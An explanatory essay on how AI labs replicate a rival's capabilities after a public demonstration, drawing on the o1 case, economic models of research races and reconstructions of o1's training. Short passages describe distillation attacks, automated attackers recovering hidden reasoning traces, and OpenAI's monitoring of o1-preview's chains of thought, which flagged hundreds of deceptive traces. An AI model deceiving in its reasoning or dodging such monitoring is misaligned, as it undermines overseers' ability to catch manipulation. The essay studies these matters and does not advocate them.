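# Replicating frontier AI methods after a public demonstration that they work

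## What a rival can learn from a public demonstration

When one company announces an AI system with a new ability and keeps the method secret, other companies regularly offer systems that can do much the same within months. How they do this is disputed. They may find the method themselves once they know the goal is achievable, piece it together from hints and published research, or train their own systems on text that the leader's system produced. If they succeed mainly because they know the goal is achievable, hiding the method and policing customers will delay them little. Guarding the text can preserve a company's lead for longer if its rivals depend on that text.

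### How engineers build a language model

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Engineers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large collection of documents through the program and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well which word comes next. The result is called a base model. Pretraining GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a figure Ben Cottier cites in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022).

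A base model given a question may answer it or add three more questions, since both are plausible continuations. So engineers train it further on narrower material, a stage called post-training. They can give it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the results, and this approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its model a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

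A company that already owns a strong base model has finished pretraining, so if the leader's advance lies in post-training, the follower has only that part left to work out. Much recent progress does come from post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, lists it as a growing source of improvement.

A model that answers a hard arithmetic problem immediately has to commit to the first digit before it has worked anything out. Models do better when they write out the steps first. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to many pages, including false starts and corrections. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. Every word of the trace takes computation, so a reasoning model uses more test-time compute, which is the computation used for answering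 rather than training.

Customers of the large companies use a model through a website or a paid software interface (an API), while the model itself runs on the provider's machines. The provider can therefore remove the reasoning trace from the reply and return only the answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. The answers and any visible reasoning that customers receive are the model's outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that traces can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them especially valuable for training another model. Hiding traces does not fully protect them, since OpenAI's own tests showed that automated attackers could often recover the hidden text before the company strengthened its safeguards.

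### The example of o1

In AI, an existence proof is a public demonstration that a capability can be achieved, whether or not the developer discloses the method. The standard recent example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students, with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the source of the gain but did not explain how to reproduce it. It also withheld the raw reasoning traces, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons, and showed users a model-generated summary instead. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released their own reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5.

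### Six channels

A follower is a developer that attains a capability after another developer, the leader, has shown it publicly. The capability can reach the follower through at least six channels, which differ in what the follower receives and how much control the leader has.

- The feasibility signal is the bare information that a capability can be reached. It fixes the destination and leaves the route open.
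- Method clues are public information that points to the route and falls short of a usable recipe. A sentence in an announcement can be a clue, and so can a job advertisement or a pattern in the model's behaviour.
- Published research includes papers, datasets and free software, much of it from parties other than the leader. Cottier traced one such tool, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, through the code behind four large models that other organisations built after GPT-3, in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022). This channel would exist without any demonstration, though the demonstration may tell a follower which of a hundred papers deserves a year of work.
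- Outputs can serve as training material for another model, a practice that engineers call distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Doing it to a competitor's model can yield powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of having done so.
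- Staff who move take knowledge with them, including the knowledge of what failed, which rarely appears in print. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, left OpenAI for its competitor DeepMind in October 2019, some seven months before OpenAI published GPT-3.
- Theft of code or weights would hand over the finished thing. Cottier quoted two security specialists on the subject in 2022. One could not think of a case, and the other knew only of an exercise in which Microsoft's own testers had stolen a model by phishing. That is weak evidence of absence, since neither thief nor victim has much reason to advertise.

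None of these channels gives a rival computing hardware. In Cottier's study of GPT-3's successors, access to computing power was the largest obstacle and engineering expertise the second largest, so two rivals with the same information could still replicate a method years apart.

A rival can use a model's answers in two ways. A researcher might read fifty of them and notice that the model keeps checking its own work, which is a clue to the method, while a company might train its own model on fifty million of them, which is distillation. Independent replication means reaching a similar capability without using the leader's code, weights or data, or training on its outputs, so it rules out distillation but not reading the answers for clues. A follower that replicated independently may therefore still have learned a good deal from the leader.

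### Why hiding the reasoning does not close every channel

A provider that sells a model through an interface controls the text that leaves its machines. It can hide the model's reasoning trace, close suspicious accounts and bind customers by contract. OpenAI's services agreement generally forbids customers to use outputs to develop competing models, according to *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK). Anthropic claimed in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (The Straits Times), but this figure is based on the company's own count.

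None of this stops rivals from learning that the capability is possible. A company has to tell customers what a model can do in order to sell it, and customers can test the claim for the price of a subscription. A rival that is not a customer can rely on a credible benchmark score in the news. No contract can take that knowledge away. The developer could keep rivals from learning this only by never showing the capability, but then it could not sell the capability.

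Clues about the method are harder to judge because a provider can reduce them by keeping quiet, though it cannot remove them while buyers can observe how the product behaves. Buyers can time the replies, and a long wait before a short answer suggests a long hidden computation. They can also see where the model is strong. Human judges preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and coding but not on some ordinary writing tasks, as one would expect if the training relied heavily on problems with checkable answers. Prices are a poorer clue. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a newsletter post by the researcher Nathan Lambert, listed o1 at $60 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and R1 at $2.19. Lambert attributed OpenAI's higher price partly to the cost of handling long texts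 and partly to its having had the only such model on sale. An outsider could not have told from the price how much each reason contributed.

Clues can also slow a follower down. Lambert wrote that, until R1, researchers on reasoning models had been relying on "potentially misleading blog posts", and that replication efforts had since moved away from the idea that o1 ran an explicit search through possible solutions. A team that had spent the autumn of 2024 building such a search would have been better off knowing only that o1 worked.

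### Which channel saves more, and compared with what?

People close to the field disagree about how much a rival can learn from a public demonstration. EleutherAI, a research collective that set out to reproduce GPT-3, wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) that the most important driver of capabilities research was "the knowledge that scaling LLMs was possible in the first place". It called the implementation "very fungible" and pointed to the many groups that had built their own large models in the preceding two years. But EleutherAI was defending the release of its own model, so it had an interest in arguing that the model itself gave little away. The other groups may also have succeeded because they could read the paper OpenAI had published on GPT-3.

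The NSA, CISA and FBI took nearly the opposite position in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They described distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy, more than a supplement to it, and asserted that DeepSeek had used it to train R1. Lambert's post offers a third view, that new recipes seldom protect a company because "the motivation of a proof of concept or leaks" gets the knowledge out. That phrase combines the feasibility signal with leaked information, and measuring either requires separating them.

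One way to separate them is to ask how long a particular follower would take to reach a fixed level of capability under different conditions, with the same staff, base model and computing budget throughout. Let T(P) be the time it needs with published research alone and no word of the leader's success. Let T(P, F) be the time once it also has the feasibility signal, and T(P, F, O) the time once it can train on the leader's outputs as well. Then

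saving from the signal = T(P) − T(P, F)

saving from the outputs = T(P, F) − T(P, F, O)

One can add method clues, staff and stolen files in the same way, and count computation instead of months. The two units could rank these sources differently. News of success may save a company a year of hesitation without reducing the computation any training run needs, while a supply of good reasoning traces may save much of the computation that reinforcement learning would need. Anyone who collects a model's outputs knows that the model exists, so crediting the outputs with all of a follower's later progress would also credit them with the effect of the news.

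The time a rival saves from the news that a method works, and from seeing its outputs, depends on the rival, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a company would need 24 months without the news, 14 with it, and 6 with both the news and the outputs. The news saves it 10 months and the outputs save 8 more. A company that had already begun the same project might need 13 months without the news, 12 with it, and 6 with both. The news saves it one month and the outputs save six more. Both companies might publish on the same day, so their release dates would not show the difference.

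T(P) is hard to estimate because nobody observes it. It rests on the possibility of what Cottier calls multiple discovery, in which two groups reach the same result independently, probably in part because they draw on the same earlier work. The gap between the leader's release and the follower's is a poor substitute for T(P), as the gaps after GPT-3 show. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from Rethink Priorities, reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3, and that an openly released model of equal quality, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. But Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he arrived, before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", so the 7 months don't measure how much time the news saved. Meta's project took 78 days from start to trained model, including 33 for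 the training run, and the paper followed about four months after training ended. Most of the 23 months therefore passed before the project started.

Cottier did try to estimate the missing quantity. He first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had come than the field expected. The trend in training computation implied about 25 months, a looser reading of the same trend implied 2, and a remark by one researcher implied 12. He weighted these 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives an average of 11 months. His best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3's existence brought forward the work of DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten, even in a case studied with interviews and a database. He also could not tell whether inside knowledge, the publication or the excitement afterwards had caused it.

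### The available evidence

Theory can predict the direction in which another company's success should move a rival's beliefs and budget, but not the size of the effect in months. Company documents give dates and some methods, but leaders and followers both have a stake in whether people believe the follower copied, and both leave things out. Lambert praised DeepSeek's R1 report for explaining the method but complained that it lacked details of the training data, where a reader would look for signs of distillation.

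Experiments give cleaner evidence of how much a rival saves by training on a teacher model's outputs. Researchers can estimate this saving by training a model to reason with and without those outputs and comparing the cost. But they can learn almost nothing from experiments run since September 2024 about how much a rival saves by knowing that the method works, because everyone running them already knew that o1 worked.

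Cases in which a developer showed a capability but gave rivals no access come closer to isolating the effect of the demonstration itself, because rivals could not distil a system they could not query. There are few such cases, and staff still changed jobs in the meantime, which may have spread knowledge of the method. Programming contests and nuclear weapons offer comparisons outside AI. A contest scoreboard shows that someone has solved a problem without revealing the solution, and a nuclear detonation showed every government that a bomb was possible. Contests provide many examples, but each is a small puzzle that takes hours. There were only a handful of bomb projects, all very large and subject to heavy secrecy and espionage. It is uncertain how far either comparison applies to a company with a strong base model and a few thousand spare processors.

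## Theory: how another's success changes what a rival believes and tries

Suppose a company has spent two years without success on a training method that may not work, and then a competitor announces a system that does what the company was aiming for. Economists have modelled situations like this since at least the early 1990s, using examples such as drug trials and oil exploration. Their models give reasons why the news alone should speed the company up, and a few reasons why it might make the company give up or wait for others to go first.

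### Belief

Let p be the probability that the company gives the method at the outset, and let r be its yearly success rate if the method does work, so that it would wait 1/r years on average for a result. If the method works, the chance of still having nothing after t years is e^(-rt). If it doesn't, the company is certain to have nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two into the company's belief after t years without success:

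belief = p·e^(-rt) / (1 − p + p·e^(-rt))

Suppose a lab starts with a belief of p = 0.5 that a method works, and that if it does work, the lab would succeed at a rate of r = 0.5 a year. After two years without success, e^(-rt) is about 0.368, so the lab's belief falls to 0.184 / 0.684, or about 0.27. A rival's success raises it to near 1.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a game in which several players face this problem together. (In economics, a bandit is a choice between options with uncertain returns, named after the slot machine.) Each player divides its effort between a safe activity with a known return and a risky one that may produce a return after a random time or never. All players see each other's results. If K players work on the risky activity at full effort, evidence builds up K times as fast, and the t in the formula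 becomes K × t. If three companies worked on it for two years without success and saw each other's results, their belief would fall from 0.5 to about 0.05. AI companies seldom publish their failures, so each company's belief probably falls mainly because of its own failures, while a success becomes known to all of them.

In the game, one breakthrough by any player raises every player's belief that the project is good to 1. This is because Keller and colleagues assume that a bad project never produces a success and that the project is either good for all players or bad for all of them.

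A real announcement is weaker evidence, because it may be wrong. A belief of 0.27 corresponds to odds of 0.37 to 1. If announcements like the competitor's are ten times as likely when the method works as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 3.7 to 1 and the belief to 0.79. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives the example of cold fusion. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced, after a single experiment, that they had produced energy from fusion at room temperature. They had not verified the result, because they feared a competing team would get there first. Researchers elsewhere rushed to reproduce it, most of them failed, and the work tapered off. For a while the announcement affected other laboratories' effort as a true one would have. A false claim about a model on sale should not last as long, since customers can check it.

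### From belief to budget

A company deciding whether to continue a project can multiply its estimated chance of success by the payoff and subtract the remaining cost. If the payoff is 30 and the remaining cost is 10, in millions of dollars, the project is worth 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4 at a 20% chance of success and 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 at 90%, and it breaks even at a one-in-three chance.

The company with nothing to show began with a belief of 0.5, at which the project was worth 5. Its belief fell below one third, the break-even point, after about 17 months. By the end of the second year the project was worth about −2, even if the remaining cost was still only 10. The competitor's news is valuable to this company because it raises its belief back above one third. News that raised another company's belief from 40% to 60% would make its project look better but wouldn't change any decision, because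 40% is already above break-even.

This calculation makes companies quit too early, since carrying on also produces information. Keller and colleagues worked out when a patient player should stop. Let s be the yearly return on the safe activity, g the average yearly return on the risky one if it is good, and m the yearly discount rate divided by r. A single player should stop when the belief falls to

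m·s / ((m + 1)(g − s) + m·s)

With s = 10, g = 30, a discount rate of 10% and r = 0.5, m is 0.2 and the player should stop when their belief falls to about 0.08. A player who compared only this year's returns would stop at one third. Starting from even odds, belief takes almost five years of failure to fall to 0.08. A patient company could therefore still be working on its project when the competitor's news arrives, in which case the news would not restart an abandoned project.

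Belief can also affect how hard a company works. In Hussain's model, a firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if it knew the innovation was possible, multiplied by the probability it assigns to that. Raising that probability from 0.27 to 1 would multiply effort by 3.7, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 would add only a ninth. Hussain's race ends when the first firm wins a patent, so applying the rule to a follower who carries on afterwards is an extrapolation.

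### Narrowing the search

A company that knows some method works still has to find it. If it has n equally likely approaches and tests one a month, it finds the right one after (n + 1)/2 months on average. That is 5.5 months with ten approaches, or 1.5 months if clues leave only two.

Learning only that somebody has succeeded can keep the company searching, even though it rules out none of the ten approaches. Suppose the company initially believes there is a 50% chance that one of the ten will work. After five failed tests, its belief falls to one third, the break-even point in the earlier example, and it may stop. If it then learns that somebody has succeeded, and assumes that the successful approach is on its list, it tests the remaining five and finds the right one in three more months on average.

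Clues can also be wrong. If a clue leads a company to spend two months on two wrong approaches before turning to the other eight, the company needs 6.5 months on average, a month more than with no clue. Teams that built explicit search programs to imitate o1 were in roughly that position. A clue that is right half the time still brings the average down to 4 months.

The time saved also depends on hardware. A company that can test five approaches at once needs 1.5 months on average with ten candidates and one month with two, so good clues save it only half a month. Without clues, it uses more computation instead. Clues save the most calendar time for followers who have to test their ideas one by one.

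### When a rival's success discourages

Companies usually lose when a rival succeeds, unlike the players in the game that Keller and colleagues analysed. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which firms don't know how hard the project is, and so don't know its hazard rate (the chance of success per unit of time, r above). When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, the firm falls behind and is less likely to win. But the firm may also conclude that the project is easier than it thought, a reaction that Choi summed up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Whether the rival's success is good or bad news for the firm depends on which effect is larger.

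In the earlier example, a competitor's success can either encourage or deter the company. It raises the company's belief that the method works from 0.2 to 0.9, but it may also reduce what the company would earn by finishing second. If second place is worth 15, the project is worth 3.5 and the company should start. If second place is worth 10, the project is worth −1 and the company should stay out, even though it is now almost sure the method works. The company should therefore follow only if second place is worth more than about 11. An exclusive patent would leave the second firm with little, but several companies can sell similar language models to the same customers.

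In earlier economic models, a follower drops out as soon as the leader gets slightly ahead, or slows down as it falls behind. Firms in those models already know how difficult the project is, so a follower learns from a rival's success only that it is losing. As Hussain explains, Choi reached the opposite result. When one firm moves on to the next stage, its rival learns that something it had thought impossible can be done, and speeds up.

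A follower may speed up for other reasons, however. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found that when firms build up knowledge as they go, the firm behind will under some conditions work harder to catch up. Suppose a company doubled its research budget in the month after o1 appeared. It may have learned that the task was easier than it thought, as in Choi's account, or it may have believed all along that the task was this easy and become afraid of falling behind.

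In its literature review, *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) credits Choi with the result that an early success always benefits the opponent. Choi's own summary is more cautious, and the example above shows why it should be. The review also lists reasons a leader might reveal progress anyway, such as showing strength and commitment to the race, driving out competitors who dislike risk, or establishing prior art, which stops others from patenting the idea. Choi thought his model might also explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. Presumably a firm has a reason to keep an innovation quiet if it expects to lose more by encouraging rivals than it would earn from the innovation.

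### Waiting for somebody else to try

If companies learn from one another's successes, each has a reason to let the others pay for the attempts. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, treated the information from experiments as a public good, which everyone can use whoever produced it, and found that players are tempted to free-ride. They also found an opposing effect, in which a player may experiment more now so that others will experiment sooner and produce results the player can use.

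Keller and colleagues found free-riding and no encouragement. When all the players behave alike, they abandon the risky project at the same belief as a single player would, regardless of how many there are. Adding companies to the race therefore doesn't increase the total effort they make before giving up. There is no encouragement because a player can persuade the others to try only by having a breakthrough, after which it has nothing left to learn from them. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, dropped the assumption that a bad project never succeeds. In their model it succeeds less often than a good one, so a single success doesn't prove that the project is good, and encouragement returns. A demonstration that is impressive but ambiguous, such as a high score on one benchmark, is closer to this second case.

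These models suggest that AI demonstrations that rivals can easily learn from speed up the second company but weaken the incentive to be first. This applies only partly to AI companies, because the players in the models do not compete for customers. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that learn while racing each other. Firms that have no success grow pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race. At any given level of optimism, a firm tends to spend more when it has more competitors. But the number of competitors also changes how fast optimism falls, so it has no simple effect on spending over time.

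All of this assumes that players can see results, but in AI, outsiders can often see only effort, such as hiring and data centre construction. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see one another's choices but not the outcomes, so a player who keeps going may have succeeded or may just be trying again. A player can therefore continue in order to make the other believe it has succeeded, and then benefit from the experiments the other runs as a result. This means rivals can come to believe that a method has worked before any announcement, even when it hasn't.

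### Bostrom's hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. Stolen model weights would be a data hazard, and arguably so would a large collection of a rival's reasoning traces.

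An idea hazard is the risk from a general idea whose details a well-prepared developer can work out alone. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. He also writes that sometimes "the mere demonstration that something (such as a nuclear bomb) is possible" makes it more likely that someone will replicate it. The category therefore covers two of the channels that matter for AI. The idea of using fission is a method clue because it identifies the energy source, and an observed explosion is a feasibility signal.

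An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary with countless possible ways to do harm faces a "vast search task", and that pointing to the most potent ones shortens it. A demonstration that shows a follower which published papers to read shortens the follower's search in the same way.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. When OpenAI withheld o1's raw reasoning, partly for competitive advantage by its own account, rivals could reasonably conclude that such traces were worth having. Bostrom also suggested that secrets may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower widens, since it may be infeasible to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. He catalogued these hazards but did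 not try to estimate how common or serious they are.

### Catch-up as a single number

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a similar idea about the gap into a model of two countries developing AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measured capability on an index that starts at 0, when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems, and reaches 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month the follower advances by

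own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Gan calls the second part diffusion. With δ at 10.6%, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, on top of the follower's own progress. The follower starts 0.058 behind, equivalent to six months. At that point it gains about 0.0062 a month from diffusion and about 0.0014 from its own research, so diffusion accounts for 81% of its initial progress.

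Diffusion helps the follower less as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, diffusion alone would halve the gap every six and a half months but never close it, so the follower has to finish catching up through its own research. This is why, in Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Gan chose δ and the follower's own research speed to make the model reproduce the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up, rather than measuring δ. Both of those durations are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the result is sensitive to them. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, a twelve-month catch-up implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. Gan describes the 81% as implied by the model and says that empirical measurements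 are still needed.

Even a well-measured δ would combine the feasibility signal, clues, publications, model outputs, departing staff and theft in one rate. The news that something is possible arrives once, when the leader shows it, but diffusion in Gan's equation continues every month while there is a gap. The equation also has no term for whether the leader has shown anything, so the follower learns even from a capability that exists only inside the leader's laboratory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race more realistically on this point, because rivals can observe internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. Diffusion in Gan's equation also does not grow with the follower's computing power, although a company needs processors to train on a rival's outputs or to test a clue.

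Gan found that halving δ would lengthen the catch-up from 12 months to 14.9, and he treats such a cut as a stand-in for better security around algorithms. Setting δ to zero in his equation, with his other numbers unchanged, gives about 20 months. A leader that stopped rivals from training on its outputs would therefore gain between zero and about eight months, depending on how much of δ the outputs supply. The model doesn't specify that share, an omission that matters most to a company deciding what to protect.

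Rapid copying also affects the leaders. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. None can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would choose together. A demonstration gives away much less than full publication, but if followers needed only to see a result to copy it, a leader would have some of the same reasons to hurry less.

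### Rivals for whom the news changes little

A demonstration that a method works is most valuable to a company that doubts the method and has the means to use it. If a company already put the chance of success at 90%, certainty raises the value of its project from 17 to 20, but it would have done the project anyway. DeepMind may have been close to this position when GPT-3 appeared, since it had already begun building larger language models.

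A company without enough computing power can be certain that a method works and still be unable to replicate it profitably. If buying processors would raise the project's cost from 10 to 40, the project would be worth −10 even if it were certain to succeed. The company's break-even belief would be above 100%, so no demonstration could persuade it to try.

Lack of skill works differently, because the news changes what the company should infer from its own failures. Once the company knows that the method works, it must treat its two years of failure as evidence that it lacks the skill to carry the method out, rather than as evidence against the method. If it had given itself even odds of having that skill, the formula for belief still applies, with p now standing for the company's chance of being good enough, and two years of failure again lower p to 0.27. The project is still worth about −2,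 so the demonstration does not change the decision.

Keller and colleagues ruled this case out by assuming that the risky project is good for everybody or for nobody. That assumption is reasonable for oil companies drilling at one site. For AI companies, whether it is reasonable depends on how alike they are. A success by a laboratory with ten times a company's hardware is weaker evidence about what that company can do than a success by a laboratory of its own size. Which of these cases fits the makers of R1 and k1.5 depends on what they believed and already had before September 2024.

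## What OpenAI disclosed about o1, and what was already public

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI published an announcement of o1 and a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. Nobody could rebuild o1 from these documents, but both contain hints about how OpenAI trained it. How much the hints helped rivals depends on what was already public, and researchers had been publishing on most of the ingredients for two or three years.

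### What the documents gave away

OpenAI credited o1's gains to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Rivals therefore knew to look for the advance in post-training. The company also called the process "highly data-efficient" but did not explain the phrase. It could mean that o1 learned more from each word than a model does in pretraining, which would be a modest claim, or that o1 needed few solutions written by people, which would matter more to a rival because expert solutions are expensive.

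OpenAI published two plots showing o1's accuracy on the AIME exam rising smoothly with the computation spent on training and on answering. Both plots used a logarithmic scale for computation, so the steady rise meant that each doubling added roughly the same number of points. A sceptical company could conclude that this was not a chance result and that a small trial run would probably show a small gain, so it could test the method cheaply before paying for a large run.

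The best-known comparison of AIME scores, 12% for GPT-4o against 74% for o1, slightly understates the gain. The 12% is 1.8 problems out of 15, but OpenAI's appendix lists GPT-4o at 9.3% with one attempt per problem, the condition under which o1 scored 74.4%. o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Customers could not check the top figures because the full o1 was not yet on sale. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6%, and a faster model, o1-mini, which scored higher than o1-preview. Rivals could therefore confirm much of the gain but had to rely on OpenAI's figures for the rest.

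The gains also differed by subject. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 59.5% with GPT-4o to 92.8% with o1 in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o placed in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. This pattern also suggested training on problems with checkable answers.

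OpenAI also published eight examples of o1-preview's raw reasoning, on problems including reading comprehension, a cipher and multi-step mathematics. In these examples, the model proposes a method, tests it and tries another when it fails. The company wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck.

A less noticed passage described a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further on programming and entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. For each problem, the system wrote many programs and submitted 50, chosen using test cases and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an expected 156 if it had chosen its submissions at random. A rival could learn from this that further training in a field where answers can be checked improves results. But the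 description of this selection method may also have encouraged the belief that o1 did something similar whenever it answered a question.

In the system card, OpenAI (2024) named the broad kinds of pretraining data: public web pages and datasets, including reasoning data and scientific literature; paywalled archives from partners; and datasets made in-house. It also said that outside testers had used versions of the model since early August, so some people outside the company knew of the capability about a month before the public did. In October, OpenAI posted a talk in which three contributors to o1 discussed skills the model had gained through reinforcement learning, such as breaking problems into sub-steps and correcting errors.

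| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, at large scale | The algorithm, and what earned a reward |
| Data | Broad categories | The training problems, and how many there were |
| Computation | Accuracy rises with more of it, in training and in answering | The amounts |
| Models | o1-preview and o1-mini, on sale | Their sizes |
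| Reasoning traces | Eight examples, and summaries for users | The raw traces of users' own questions |

### Why OpenAI hid the traces

OpenAI listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model as factors in its decision to hide o1's chain of thought, but explained only the last in detail. A developer that can read a model's reasoning may be able to catch it planning to manipulate a user. This works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so the company said it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. It did not want to show users a chain of thought that lacked this training.

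OpenAI did monitor the traces. In a test described in the system card, another model read 102,443 of o1-preview's traces and flagged 811 as deceptive, mostly for made-up or wrong information. But monitoring only requires that OpenAI can read the traces, so the company could have published them and still monitored them. Customers would then have seen some unsuitable text, and rivals would have gained training material.

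OpenAI's explanation was a small clue to how it trained o1. If OpenAI did not train the chain of thought to please users or follow policy, it was most likely shaped by whether the model solved the problem. The explanation was still compatible with a grader that checked each step for correctness.

ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, pointed out that the announcement also gave no efficiency figures and that OpenAI had fixed the amount of test-time compute without telling developers the setting. So a rival with a subscription could measure only one point on the curve OpenAI had plotted.

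### How outsiders reconstructed the method

People who believed OpenAI's statements about reinforcement learning considered four main ways o1 might have worked. In each, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and a verifier, which can be a simple program or another trained model, judges whether they are right.

- Filtering: the developer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer and trains the model on those. This is the simplest option, but it may waste a great deal of computation on failures.
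- Grading steps: the verifier scores each step of an attempt, and training makes the highly scored steps more likely.
- Guided search: the verifier steers the model while it writes. In Monte Carlo tree search, for example, a program tries several continuations, estimates the value of each and spends more time on the promising ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo worked this way.
- Splicing: the developer joins wrong attempts and a right one into a single text, with a remark between them that the earlier attempt was mistaken, and trains the model on the result.

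The fourth fitted the traces well, since they are full of such remarks. But Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, had said that his team was still discussing how to add these abilities when the model developed them on its own, so OpenAI had probably not written the corrections in by hand.

The difference between filtering and grading steps comes down to what earns a reward. Wang (2025), in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, treated an attempt as a series of reasoning steps followed by an answer, with a reward for each:

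total reward = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T + v_A

Here v₁ to v_T are the scores of the T steps and v_A is the score of the answer. A process reward uses all of these terms, while an outcome reward sets every term except v_A to zero. If a five-step solution goes wrong at the fourth step, an outcome reward counts the whole attempt as a failure, but a process reward gives credit for the first three steps and shows the model where the mistake was. Getting this extra information takes a lot of work, because someone has to label the steps or train a model to do so.

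Wang, of University College London, expected o1 to rely on process rewards and argued that a model needs something like Monte Carlo tree search while it answers. He compared language models to a chess program that learns only by predicting the moves of mediocre players. Such a program will probably stay mediocre, he said, but one that can simulate the consequences of its moves may surpass the players it learned from.

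Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* reached a similar view, starting from the price. For input, o1-preview cost as much as Anthropic's large model Claude 3 Opus ($15 per million tokens), yet a very large o1 seemed unlikely given how much text it had to generate. If the model was no bigger than GPT-4o and did not write many tokens, the price had to have another explanation. The post speculated that o1 wrote several candidates for each step, scored them and continued with the best. OpenAI would have fixed the number of candidates for customers and varied it in its own tests, which would explain the plot of accuracy against test-time compute.

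The post also gave evidence against this guess. OpenAI's representatives had said that o1 was one model, not a system of several. The published traces wander forward to an answer, as an ordinary language model's writing does, and a program that deleted and rewrote earlier steps would be harder to run for many customers. The guess also assumed that o1 wrote little, but a model that writes thousands of hidden words before a short reply uses plenty of computation without branching.

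In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1. They divided the work into four parts: giving a model basic reasoning habits, designing rewards, searching for good solutions, and learning from them. They thought OpenAI had probably used process rewards for mathematics and code, and tree search or a similar method to produce training material.

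They expected o1 to use no tree search when answering, based on OpenAI's curve and earlier research. Earlier studies had found that if a program searches very hard for the answer a trained verifier scores highest, it ends up exploiting the verifier's errors and accuracy falls. On OpenAI's curve, accuracy kept rising with more computation. So o1 probably did not depend on such a verifier when answering, and instead spent the extra computation on writing a longer chain in which it revised its own work. The published traces also fit this explanation.

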